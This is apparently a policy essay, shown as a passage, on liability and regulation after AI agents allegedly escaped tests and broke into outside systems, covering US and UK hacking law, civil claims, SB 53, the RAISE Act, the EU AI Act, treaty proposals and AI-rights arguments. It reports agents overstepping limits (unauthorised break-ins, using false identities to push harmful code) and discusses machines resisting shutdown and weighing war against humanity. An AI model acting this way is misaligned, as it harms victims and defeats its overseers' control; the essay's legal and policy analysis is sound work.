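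Calo's standard is strict. In much of American criminal law, people are reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, and OpenAI could have done that without being certain of anything. But a looser standard might not help prosecutors much under the CFAA. Its reckless damage offence applies only to someone who broke in intentionally, so prosecutors would still have to prove that a person meant to break in.

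FBI Director Kash Patel seems to want a narrower approach than Zweiback's. He told a congressional hearing that the bureau should use its resources against people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the companies' break-ins fits that description. He added that the government can't punish people for lawfully building something that a criminal then alters, but no criminal had altered these agents. Mills (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, that nobody had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI break-ins.

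### Would British law do better?

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same difficulty. A person commits its basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A tester who starts an AI agent causes a computer to perform a function. The intention doesn't have to concern any particular computer, so a tester who told an agent to break in wherever it could would probably be guilty. But Anthropic's testers meant Claude to attack a simulated target, which they had the right to attack, and didn't know it could reach anything else.

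The Act also covers recklessness in two offences. One is impairing a computer. The other, added in 2015, is causing or risking serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and it carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment in the worst cases. For both offences, however, the accused must have known that the act itself was unauthorised. A company that carelessly gave an agent access to a power grid could therefore cause the kind of damage Parliament had in mind and still have a good defence under this Act.

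### Negligence and strict liability

Victims have a better chance in the civil courts, where they usually need to show only that their case is more likely than not to be true. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to harm them. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

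The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a calculation in 1947. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an AI company could isolate its tests properly for $1 million, and a break-in would cost the victim $20 million. Before any agent has escaped from a test, a reasonable company might estimate the chance of a break-in at 1%. After the first escape, it might raise that estimate to 20%.

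| All figures invented | Before the first escape | After the first escape |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of better isolation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a break-in without it | 1% | 20% |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Negligent to do without it? | No | Yes |
| Liable under strict liability? | Yes | Yes |

If two AI agents are equally dangerous, the second victim has a stronger claim than the first because the company now has better reason to expect the danger. According to Calo, OpenAI could argue that its case had no precedent, but companies in later cases could not. He said that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

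Legal responsibility depends on when people knew, or should have known, that an agent might break into a computer, not on when the first break-in happened. Anthropic's models broke into real systems as early as April, but nobody knew until the company looked in July. OpenAI's employees had seen agents misbehave in May, so what they saw may count against the company even if the rest of the industry did not know.

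California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Its lawyers write that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, removed protections from its experimental models and overlooked signs in May that agents had escaped. OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". The warnings are much weaker evidence for California than the signs from May, because a company can expect criminals to misuse AI without expecting its own models to attack another company during a test.

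A later episode shows the opposite problem. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to International Business Times UK's account of California's allegations, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours. OpenAI could hardly argue that this escape was unforeseeable, but nobody seems to have lost anything by it, and a negligence claim requires a loss.

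Even a victim with a large repair bill might have trouble winning a negligence claim. Courts in England and in many American states, including California, often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, meaning that nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Much of the harm from hacking is purely financial.

Strict liability would make the company pay however careful it had been. Tokson said some people favour this rule for agents that break out and cause damage, while others want courts to ask whether the company was careless or the accident was unavoidable. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to the owner of a tiger who doesn't lock its cage, though he wasn't sure the comparison went that far. The owner in his comparison is negligent for leaving the cage unlocked, but in most American states a tiger's owner has to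 pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked.

### The cases in court

Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, but others have sued instead. The CFAA lets victims sue for compensation, though like prosecutors they must prove a guilty mind. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said at the end of July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action at the time.

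A small legal charity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses the company of breaking California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who knowingly gets into a computer without permission or causes someone or something else to do so. LASST expects OpenAI to blame the agents, so it also relies on a state law that took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

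The new law takes away a defence, but LASST still has to prove its case, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI could accept full responsibility for its agents and still deny that anyone there knew what the agents were doing. LASST also has to show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. LASST wants a court order against further break-ins, not compensation. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

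According to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, Florida's attorney general has requested a broader order in the state's existing suit against OpenAI. The order would ban developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, largely does not depend on who knew about the break-in. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safety, and of creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or many people, such as a factory that pollutes the air. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge agrees, the state could get an order to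 change the testing without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although the company had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The larger figure is OpenAI's own count and doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has found the same problem and that the suit seems to single it out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

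The state wants a penalty of up to $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which a company of OpenAI's size would barely notice. The court might count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the total could then be far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The order to change its practices would probably matter most.

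### The official inquiries

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began investigating OpenAI in September. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after detecting the behaviour. On 30 September he held a hearing on rogue AI. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them closely, so companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

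Hawley has proposed a bill that would directly address the missing guilty mind. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crime and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Users who recklessly deployed an agent would also be liable. Prosecutors would need to prove that the company knew in general what its agents could do, not that it knew about a particular break-in, and this would be much easier after 2026.

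RedState's opinion article *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that holding AI developers liable is like making a carmaker pay because robbers used its car to get away. The objection has some force against liability for misuse, where a criminal chooses the target, but it doesn't work for the Hugging Face case, which involved no criminal. A closer comparison would be a car on the maker's own test track that drove through the fence and into a bank. The article also argues that heavy liability would slow American companies in competing with China, which could be true whoever was to blame for a break-in.

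The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Australia's parliament is holding an inquiry into the Medicare break-in. California began an investigation before suing, and it complains that OpenAI answered its formal demands mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

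### Is there a gap at all?

Some lawyers and security specialists think there is no gap in legal responsibility. An adviser at the security company KnowBe4 argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that an agent isn't a separate party in law just because it chooses its own steps. A company decides what the agent can reach, which tools it has and who watches it, so the company is responsible. On this view "misconfiguration", the word Meta used, is no excuse and may even be evidence of negligence, because it means somebody failed to restrict access. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that a company can't avoid responsibility just by saying the AI acted on its own.

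A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity gives this view some support. Perplexity's agent entered Amazon customers' accounts to shop for them, with their permission, and allegedly continued after Amazon told it to stop. A federal judge applied the ordinary rules of the CFAA and found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims. The judge granted an order against Perplexity, but the order is on hold during an appeal. The agent's autonomy didn't create a gap in the law in that case, but Perplexity had built the agent to enter those accounts and knew that Amazon objected, whereas nobody at OpenAI had sent agents to Hugging Face.

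More than one party may also have deployed the agent. Irregular provided the environment in which Anthropic's models escaped. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic when, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took real actions that nobody had approved. In one of the worst runs, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project. A victim might have to choose between suing the company that made the model and the government that set it the task. This would complicate a claim but not defeat it, because courts are used to dividing blame between defendants.

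The reply is therefore mostly right about compensation, because a careless company with money is an ordinary defendant in a civil court. It is mostly wrong about crime, since an act that would send a human hacker to prison may leave nobody to convict, even when the company was careless. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which has a stake in the question, regards liability for autonomous AI as unsettled.

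Victims also can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, and Australia's government learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI. If the companies had kept quiet, the victims might never have known they had a reason to sue. Strict liability wouldn't solve this problem, and it might make companies less willing to look for break-ins or report them.

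### When nobody is left to sue

Compensation comes after the harm, so it requires a surviving victim, a working court and a defendant who can pay. Hugging Face had all three, but a large enough disaster would remove them all.

A company held liable for a large enough disaster could not pay the damages. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its agent causes a disaster that kills a million people. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, the company would owe $10 trillion. It would go bankrupt, and most of the victims' families would get little. Since the company can't lose more than it has, it also has no more financial reason to prevent 100 million deaths than to prevent 100,000.

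A court order could fail even if OpenAI were still solvent. The company can obey an order to keep its agents away from other people's computers as long as it controls the agents. If an agent had copied itself to computers OpenAI couldn't control, a judge could fine the company every day without stopping the agent.

If a machine killed everyone, no one would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear the case. A company that cared only about its legal bills would spend up to $10,000 to prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million break-in, because that is the expected cost. It would spend nothing to prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction, which would add nothing to its expected bill. The people who run the company would presumably want to stay alive, but the threat of a lawsuit would give them no further reason to guard against extinction.

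## Do the new AI laws address the danger, and what else has been proposed?

Liability for a break-in applies only after something has gone wrong, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union (EU) have also passed laws meant to prevent AI disasters, including those caused by machines that escape human control. This counts against the claim that existing law overlooks superintelligence because it deals only with human conduct. The laws may still be unable to stop anyone from building a dangerous machine.

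### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

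The central term is "catastrophic risk". In the full text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

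- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore covers both a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot and a machine that acts by itself, with the same threshold of harm for each.

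It also avoids the problem of the missing guilty mind, because the test is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. The comparison is a little awkward, because a killing is usually murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind, so a court would have to decide which state of mind to imagine. Cyberattacks don't raise this problem because the definition covers them whether or not a human would have been guilty.

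A superintelligence that escaped and started killing people would fit this definition in two ways, so at least one law covers such a machine. But the definition mostly determines what companies have to write about.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including any that get round human oversight. When the company releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The company may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

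SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be. If a company promises in its framework to stop training a model that reaches a certain level of ability, it breaks the law by carrying on, but it doesn't have to make that promise. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. A large developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Losing control of a model is not in itself a violation. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have to report incidents.

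Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the behaviour of OpenAI's agents met that description.

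A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill shows that the narrowness was deliberate. Changes to earlier drafts included limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This spares companies from filing many reports about trivial faults, but the state may never hear about some near misses, which would be the most useful warnings of a disaster that left no second chance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

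Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and follows SB 53 closely, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

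The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Makers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list includes both misuse and loss of control and does not rank them.

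Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is closer to a ban on building dangerous systems than anything in SB 53, but each company sets its own standard. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. But the Act's main duties concern models that companies put on that market, so they give the Commission little power over a model that an American company trains in the United States and uses only inside the company, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

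| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Covers loss of control? | Largest penalty | Can the authorities stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, in the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | They can take it off the EU market |

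### Britain's approach

Britain has no comparable law. On 29 January 2026, in the second Lords debate on the subject that month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what the government would do to secure an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that Britain regulates most AI systems at the point of use, through existing regulators, because they best understand the risks in their own fields. For example, the data protection regulator had issued guidance on AI, and the financial regulator was reviewing AI's effects on banking.

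Regulating AI one sector at a time suits a program that reads X-rays, because a health regulator can check whether it misses tumours. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that this approach would fail with superintelligence, since nobody can regulate "the use of something more intelligent than the regulator" that way. The approach can also miss dangers from much weaker machines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't in use in any sector, because OpenAI was still testing them. A regulator who waits for a product to reach hospitals or banks can't prevent that kind of break-in.

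The government's AI Security Institute does examine models earlier. Baroness Lloyd said it had tested more than 30 of them, and that its findings had led companies to improve their safeguards. But the tests are voluntary. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, wanted the government to consult on making them compulsory. The minister wouldn't speculate about future legislation.

Several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought it could not be enforced, and Lord Patel said that moratoriums don't work. Baroness Neville-Jones called one "highly desirable" but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried that if Britain and its allies stopped, North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build a superintelligence first.

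### A treaty to stop anyone building it

Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wants to ban superintelligence. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, he argues that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. He proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then persuade other states to join a global ban.

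A ban on developing superintelligence would gain very little time if only one country adopted it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would be led by the United States and China and enforced worldwide.

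The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, and would require permission and monitoring for training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold at which SB 53 begins to require paperwork. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

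Inspectors would enforce the limit by keeping track of AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing ones, using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore reach the treaty's upper limit in

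10^24 ÷ (16 × 5 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

or about four years. A small laboratory could keep its own computers, but a company that wanted to train a large model within months would need far more chips than it could lawfully hide.

This partly answers Lord Markham, who told the Lords that a superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret than a nuclear bomb. The most advanced models currently need thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make, and Al-Qaeda could not assemble a computer centre of that size unnoticed. His worry would become more realistic if researchers learned to train equally capable models with much less computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their treaty would also ban some research on AI methods. That ban would be harder to enforce than controls on chips, because inspectors can't see what researchers are thinking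 about.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has other drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Some of the enforcement powers could help authoritarian governments. The ban might last for decades, until researchers learned how to build a superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

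They think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented attack by people misusing AI, and they want the treaty mainly to prevent a takeover by machines. It would also give some protection against criminals, because nobody could train more powerful tools for them. But it would leave today's models available, and those are already very good at hacking.

### Force that people can predict

MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends a treaty of this kind because he thinks nothing weaker would work. He wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argues that, even setting aside every moral objection, such attacks could not prevent extinction. If one executive died or one company closed, others would buy the same chips and carry on. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would not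 save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die slightly later.

According to Yudkowsky, a ban has to apply everywhere, and only states can enforce one everywhere. He admits that this means force, but says it would be predictable and avoidable, unlike the force a bandit or an assassin uses. He compares it to tax law: people who pay their taxes know they won't go to prison for tax evasion, and anyone could avoid the force behind the treaty by not building a superintelligence. One commenter objected that governments also use force unpredictably, for instance when officials make exceptions to their own rules. That is a fair point about many governments, but it is hard to see who else could inspect every large computer centre in the world.

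Yudkowsky's willingness to use military force is much more controversial. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret computer centre, he would have other countries warn it to shut the centre down and, if it refused, destroy the centre with conventional weapons. North Korea has about 50 nuclear bombs, by the estimate he uses. He doesn't expect it to retaliate with them, but he would accept the risk. In his 2023 proposal, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that countries should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban.

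Whether this is reasonable depends on how likely the machine disaster is. Suppose that an airstrike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, which makes its expected toll a million deaths. If the computer centre could produce a machine that kills all 8 billion people, and the strike would certainly prevent it, the strike saves lives on average once the chance of that disaster exceeds 1 in 8,000. The strike will therefore seem obviously right to someone who puts the chance at 10% and monstrous to someone who puts it at one in a million. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reviewed the book that Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and called its central thesis unproven. A government that ordered the strike would be risking war on the basis of that thesis.

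Critics say that enforcing such a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that people predicted the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, yet governments greatly slowed their spread without controlling everyone's daily life. The comparison supports him on tyranny, since very few people want to spend billions of dollars on an illegal computer centre. It is less reassuring about whether the ban would work. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and humanity has survived, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it might not survive even one violation of the ban. The nuclear precedent suggests that a treaty could delay superintelligence, which would be enough only if researchers used the time to work out how to control it.

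Supporters also point to treaties on other dangers. Lord Hunt mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Lord Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It took until 2009 for every country to ratify the protocol, though Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that every country had signed it within two years. Companies had also found substitutes for most of the chemicals it banned, whereas a country that gives up superintelligence has no comparable substitute.

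### Machines with a duty to obey the law

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, instead proposes putting legal duties on the machines. The proposal starts from the law on people who act for others. An employee who commits a crime can't escape responsibility by saying that the boss ordered it. Developers would likewise design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even when breaking the law would benefit the user.

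AI agents built to follow the law would be useful against criminals. A gang that told one to break into a hospital's computers would have to find another agent or do the work itself. Legally requiring developers to build such agents might also help with the lack of criminal intent in the 2026 break-ins. A court could hold a company responsible for an agent that broke the law, without having to find that anyone had intended a break-in.

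Laws written for people may not suit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when a system does them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For example, anyone may ask a public office for documents, but an AI agent that sent ten million lawful requests overnight could paralyse the office. Legislators could limit the number of requests after the first incident, but a much cleverer machine might keep finding harmful actions that nobody had thought to ban. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

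The main objection is that nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably obeys the law. The attack on Hugging Face showed that knowing the rules isn't enough. A machine might also obey only to avoid punishment, and would then stop once it was strong enough to escape it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* therefore considers machines that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. This idea comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought a legal system needs at least some people to regard its rules this way.

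Teaching a machine to accept the law may be easier than teaching it everything that people value, because the law is written down and courts have applied it to millions of cases. But it still requires giving the machine the right goals, and people who fear superintelligence think nobody has solved that problem. Law-following would probably work best for ordinary agents, whose mistakes people can find and correct.

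### Rights for machines

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue those who harmed them. Companies already have these rights. Their proposal doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious or deserve kindness, and it doesn't include a right to vote.

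Salib and Goldstein first consider present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, the owner will want to switch the first system off. The system then has a reason to resist, and because the police and the army would help the owner, it has a reason to disable them too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

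Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine wouldn't trust it. Keeping a faulty system running costs its owner money every day, so the machine would expect people to withdraw the right eventually. People might also see machines growing stronger and decide to attack while they could still win.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein show this with a simple sale. In the table, the first number in each pair is how well the buyer does and the second is how well the seller does.

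| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| The seller keeps the goods and the buyer keeps the money | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The seller delivers but the buyer doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| The buyer pays but the seller doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| The seller delivers and the buyer pays | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without a contract, the buyer always does better by not paying. If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 instead of 3, and if the seller doesn't, the buyer gets 1 instead of 0. The seller is in the same position, so no sale takes place and each ends up with 1. With a contract, a court makes whoever cheats pay compensation and costs. Someone who cheats an honest partner now gets only 2, so both keep the bargain and get 3.

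Salib and Goldstein rely on many small bargains between people and machines, rather than a single contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the breach. People might, for example, supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain is small enough for a court to enforce, and together they would make peace worth more to both sides than victory.

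A rough calculation shows when this would work. Let *T* be what a machine gains from trade each year, and *r* the rate at which it discounts the future, like an interest rate. Let *w* be its chance of winning a war against humanity and *A* the value of winning. If we ignore what it would lose by failing, the machine prefers peace if

*T* ÷ *r* > *w* × *A*

With invented values of 10 for *T*, 5% for *r* and 300 for *A*, permanent trade is worth 200. A machine with a 50% chance of winning values war at 150, so it trades. If its chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 270 and it attacks. It also attacks with a 50% chance of winning if *T*, its yearly gain from trade, falls to 5, because trade is then worth only 100.

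A superintelligence might change both numbers for the worse, because it would be more likely to win a war and would need less from people. Salib and Goldstein largely accept this. They designed their proposal for machines of "moderate power", which have roughly human abilities and might lose a war. They think law can do little about machines that could reliably overpower humanity.

They add that even a superintelligence might not be that powerful, and that it might have reasons to trade with humans for longer than people expect. Suppose a machine's time is worth $1,000 an hour when it designs drugs, and it also needs samples sorted. It would do better to pay a person $20 an hour than to sort them itself, even if it could sort much faster. But if it could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would give the sorting to the copy. People would keep the job only while computing power was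 scarce enough to make copies expensive.

The rights could also make a hostile machine stronger. Holden Karnofsky worried that machines would secretly pay people to buy property and do physical work for them, and under this proposal they could do so openly. Salib and Goldstein reply that courts could deter a machine that owned property by threatening to fine it. They also argue that any effect the rights have is likely to be good. That is plausible if the machine wants to keep trading, but a machine that was only waiting until it could win would trade in the same way, and people would be paying it in the meantime.

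## Why do some think people using AI are the greater danger?

Lawmakers and campaigners have mostly tried to guard against both runaway machines and human attackers. Some writers think the machines get too much of the attention. They expect people with AI tools to become capable of mass killing before any machine tries it, and some of them doubt that a superintelligence will ever exist.

### The superintelligent criminal

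An early version of this view appeared in the comments under *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an online debate about whether people should work out how to make advanced AI safe before building it. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thought a machine would learn its goals from experience, so people would have to educate it well and could not simply design it to be safe. He pointed out that parents can't choose to have only babies who will never become criminals.

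One reader wrote that superhuman criminals who keep improving themselves exist only in comic books, but that an unfriendly self-improving machine would be a real one, with no superhero to help. Another replied that society improves faster than any of its parts, as Robin Hanson has also argued, and that governments break up or restrain any part that grows too powerful. This reader thought it made more sense to fear people whose tools magnify their wills, and that talk of a superintelligent criminal might even do harm by distracting everyone from them.

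The first reader offered successful revolutions as a counterexample, since part of society overthrew a government that was trying to stop it. The second reader answered that large, powerful democracies have a different history. The first then asked whether a machine could recruit human allies and give them powerful tools. The second was thinking of machines that work properly as tools, and the first complained that on this view nobody could ever blame the machine. The first said that if a man and a machine conquered the world together and the machine then killed him, the second would say the man had used it incorrectly. The second denied this and said machines are agents too.

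Part of this disagreement is about words. In *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Bradley Love (2016) argues that machines will threaten people only when humans direct them, through malice or carelessness. He imagines an AI system controlling America's nuclear missiles during the Cold War. A reactor melts down and the power grid fails, so the system concludes that the Soviet Union has attacked. The president tells it to stand down, but because his voice is shaking, the system concludes that someone is forcing him and launches the missiles, wiping out humanity.

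Love blames human incompetence for this disaster because the machine only followed its programming. People who fear superintelligence would call it a loss of control, since the machine killed everyone though nobody wanted it to, and the president couldn't stop it. Both descriptions are accurate. But fear of prison would not have stopped the machine, so for choosing a remedy, Love's example counts as a danger from machines.

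The claim that tools magnify a person's will has more substance. In the earlier example, a lone plotter was much more likely than a group of 50 to stay hidden for a year. With 49 AI agents, he might do the group's work and stay as well hidden as before, which would remove one of the main limits on human violence.

A malicious person using AI would still face limits, because the police could arrest him and the threat of prison might deter him. Malicious people also have conflicting goals, as a doomsday cult and a ransomware gang do, and most people with the same tools would oppose them. To threaten humanity, such a person would need a weapon so destructive that one successful attack was enough.

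### Sotos's calculation

John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks biotechnology could provide that weapon. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he separates the mind that directs an attack from the means it uses. A superintelligence that could neither communicate nor move anything would harm nobody. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security services, and about a million people died in two years. He couldn't have caused those deaths in Switzerland, without those services. Sotos concludes that people should worry first about the means, which humans already control.

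He calls software a "savant" if it greatly outperforms people in only one or a few fields, as a pocket calculator does. Because a superintelligence would have to excel at almost everything, he reasons that software with extraordinary skill in biology must come before it. This doesn't strictly follow, since one system could acquire all its skills at once. But useful biology software already exists, and a murderer could use such software before it excelled at anything else.

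Sotos then calculates how much danger a superintelligence would add. Let *N* be the number of people able to end civilisation and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and *P* is small, civilisation has an even chance of lasting

0.693 ÷ (*N* × *P*) years

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This is the formula from the discussion of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, rearranged to give a length of time.

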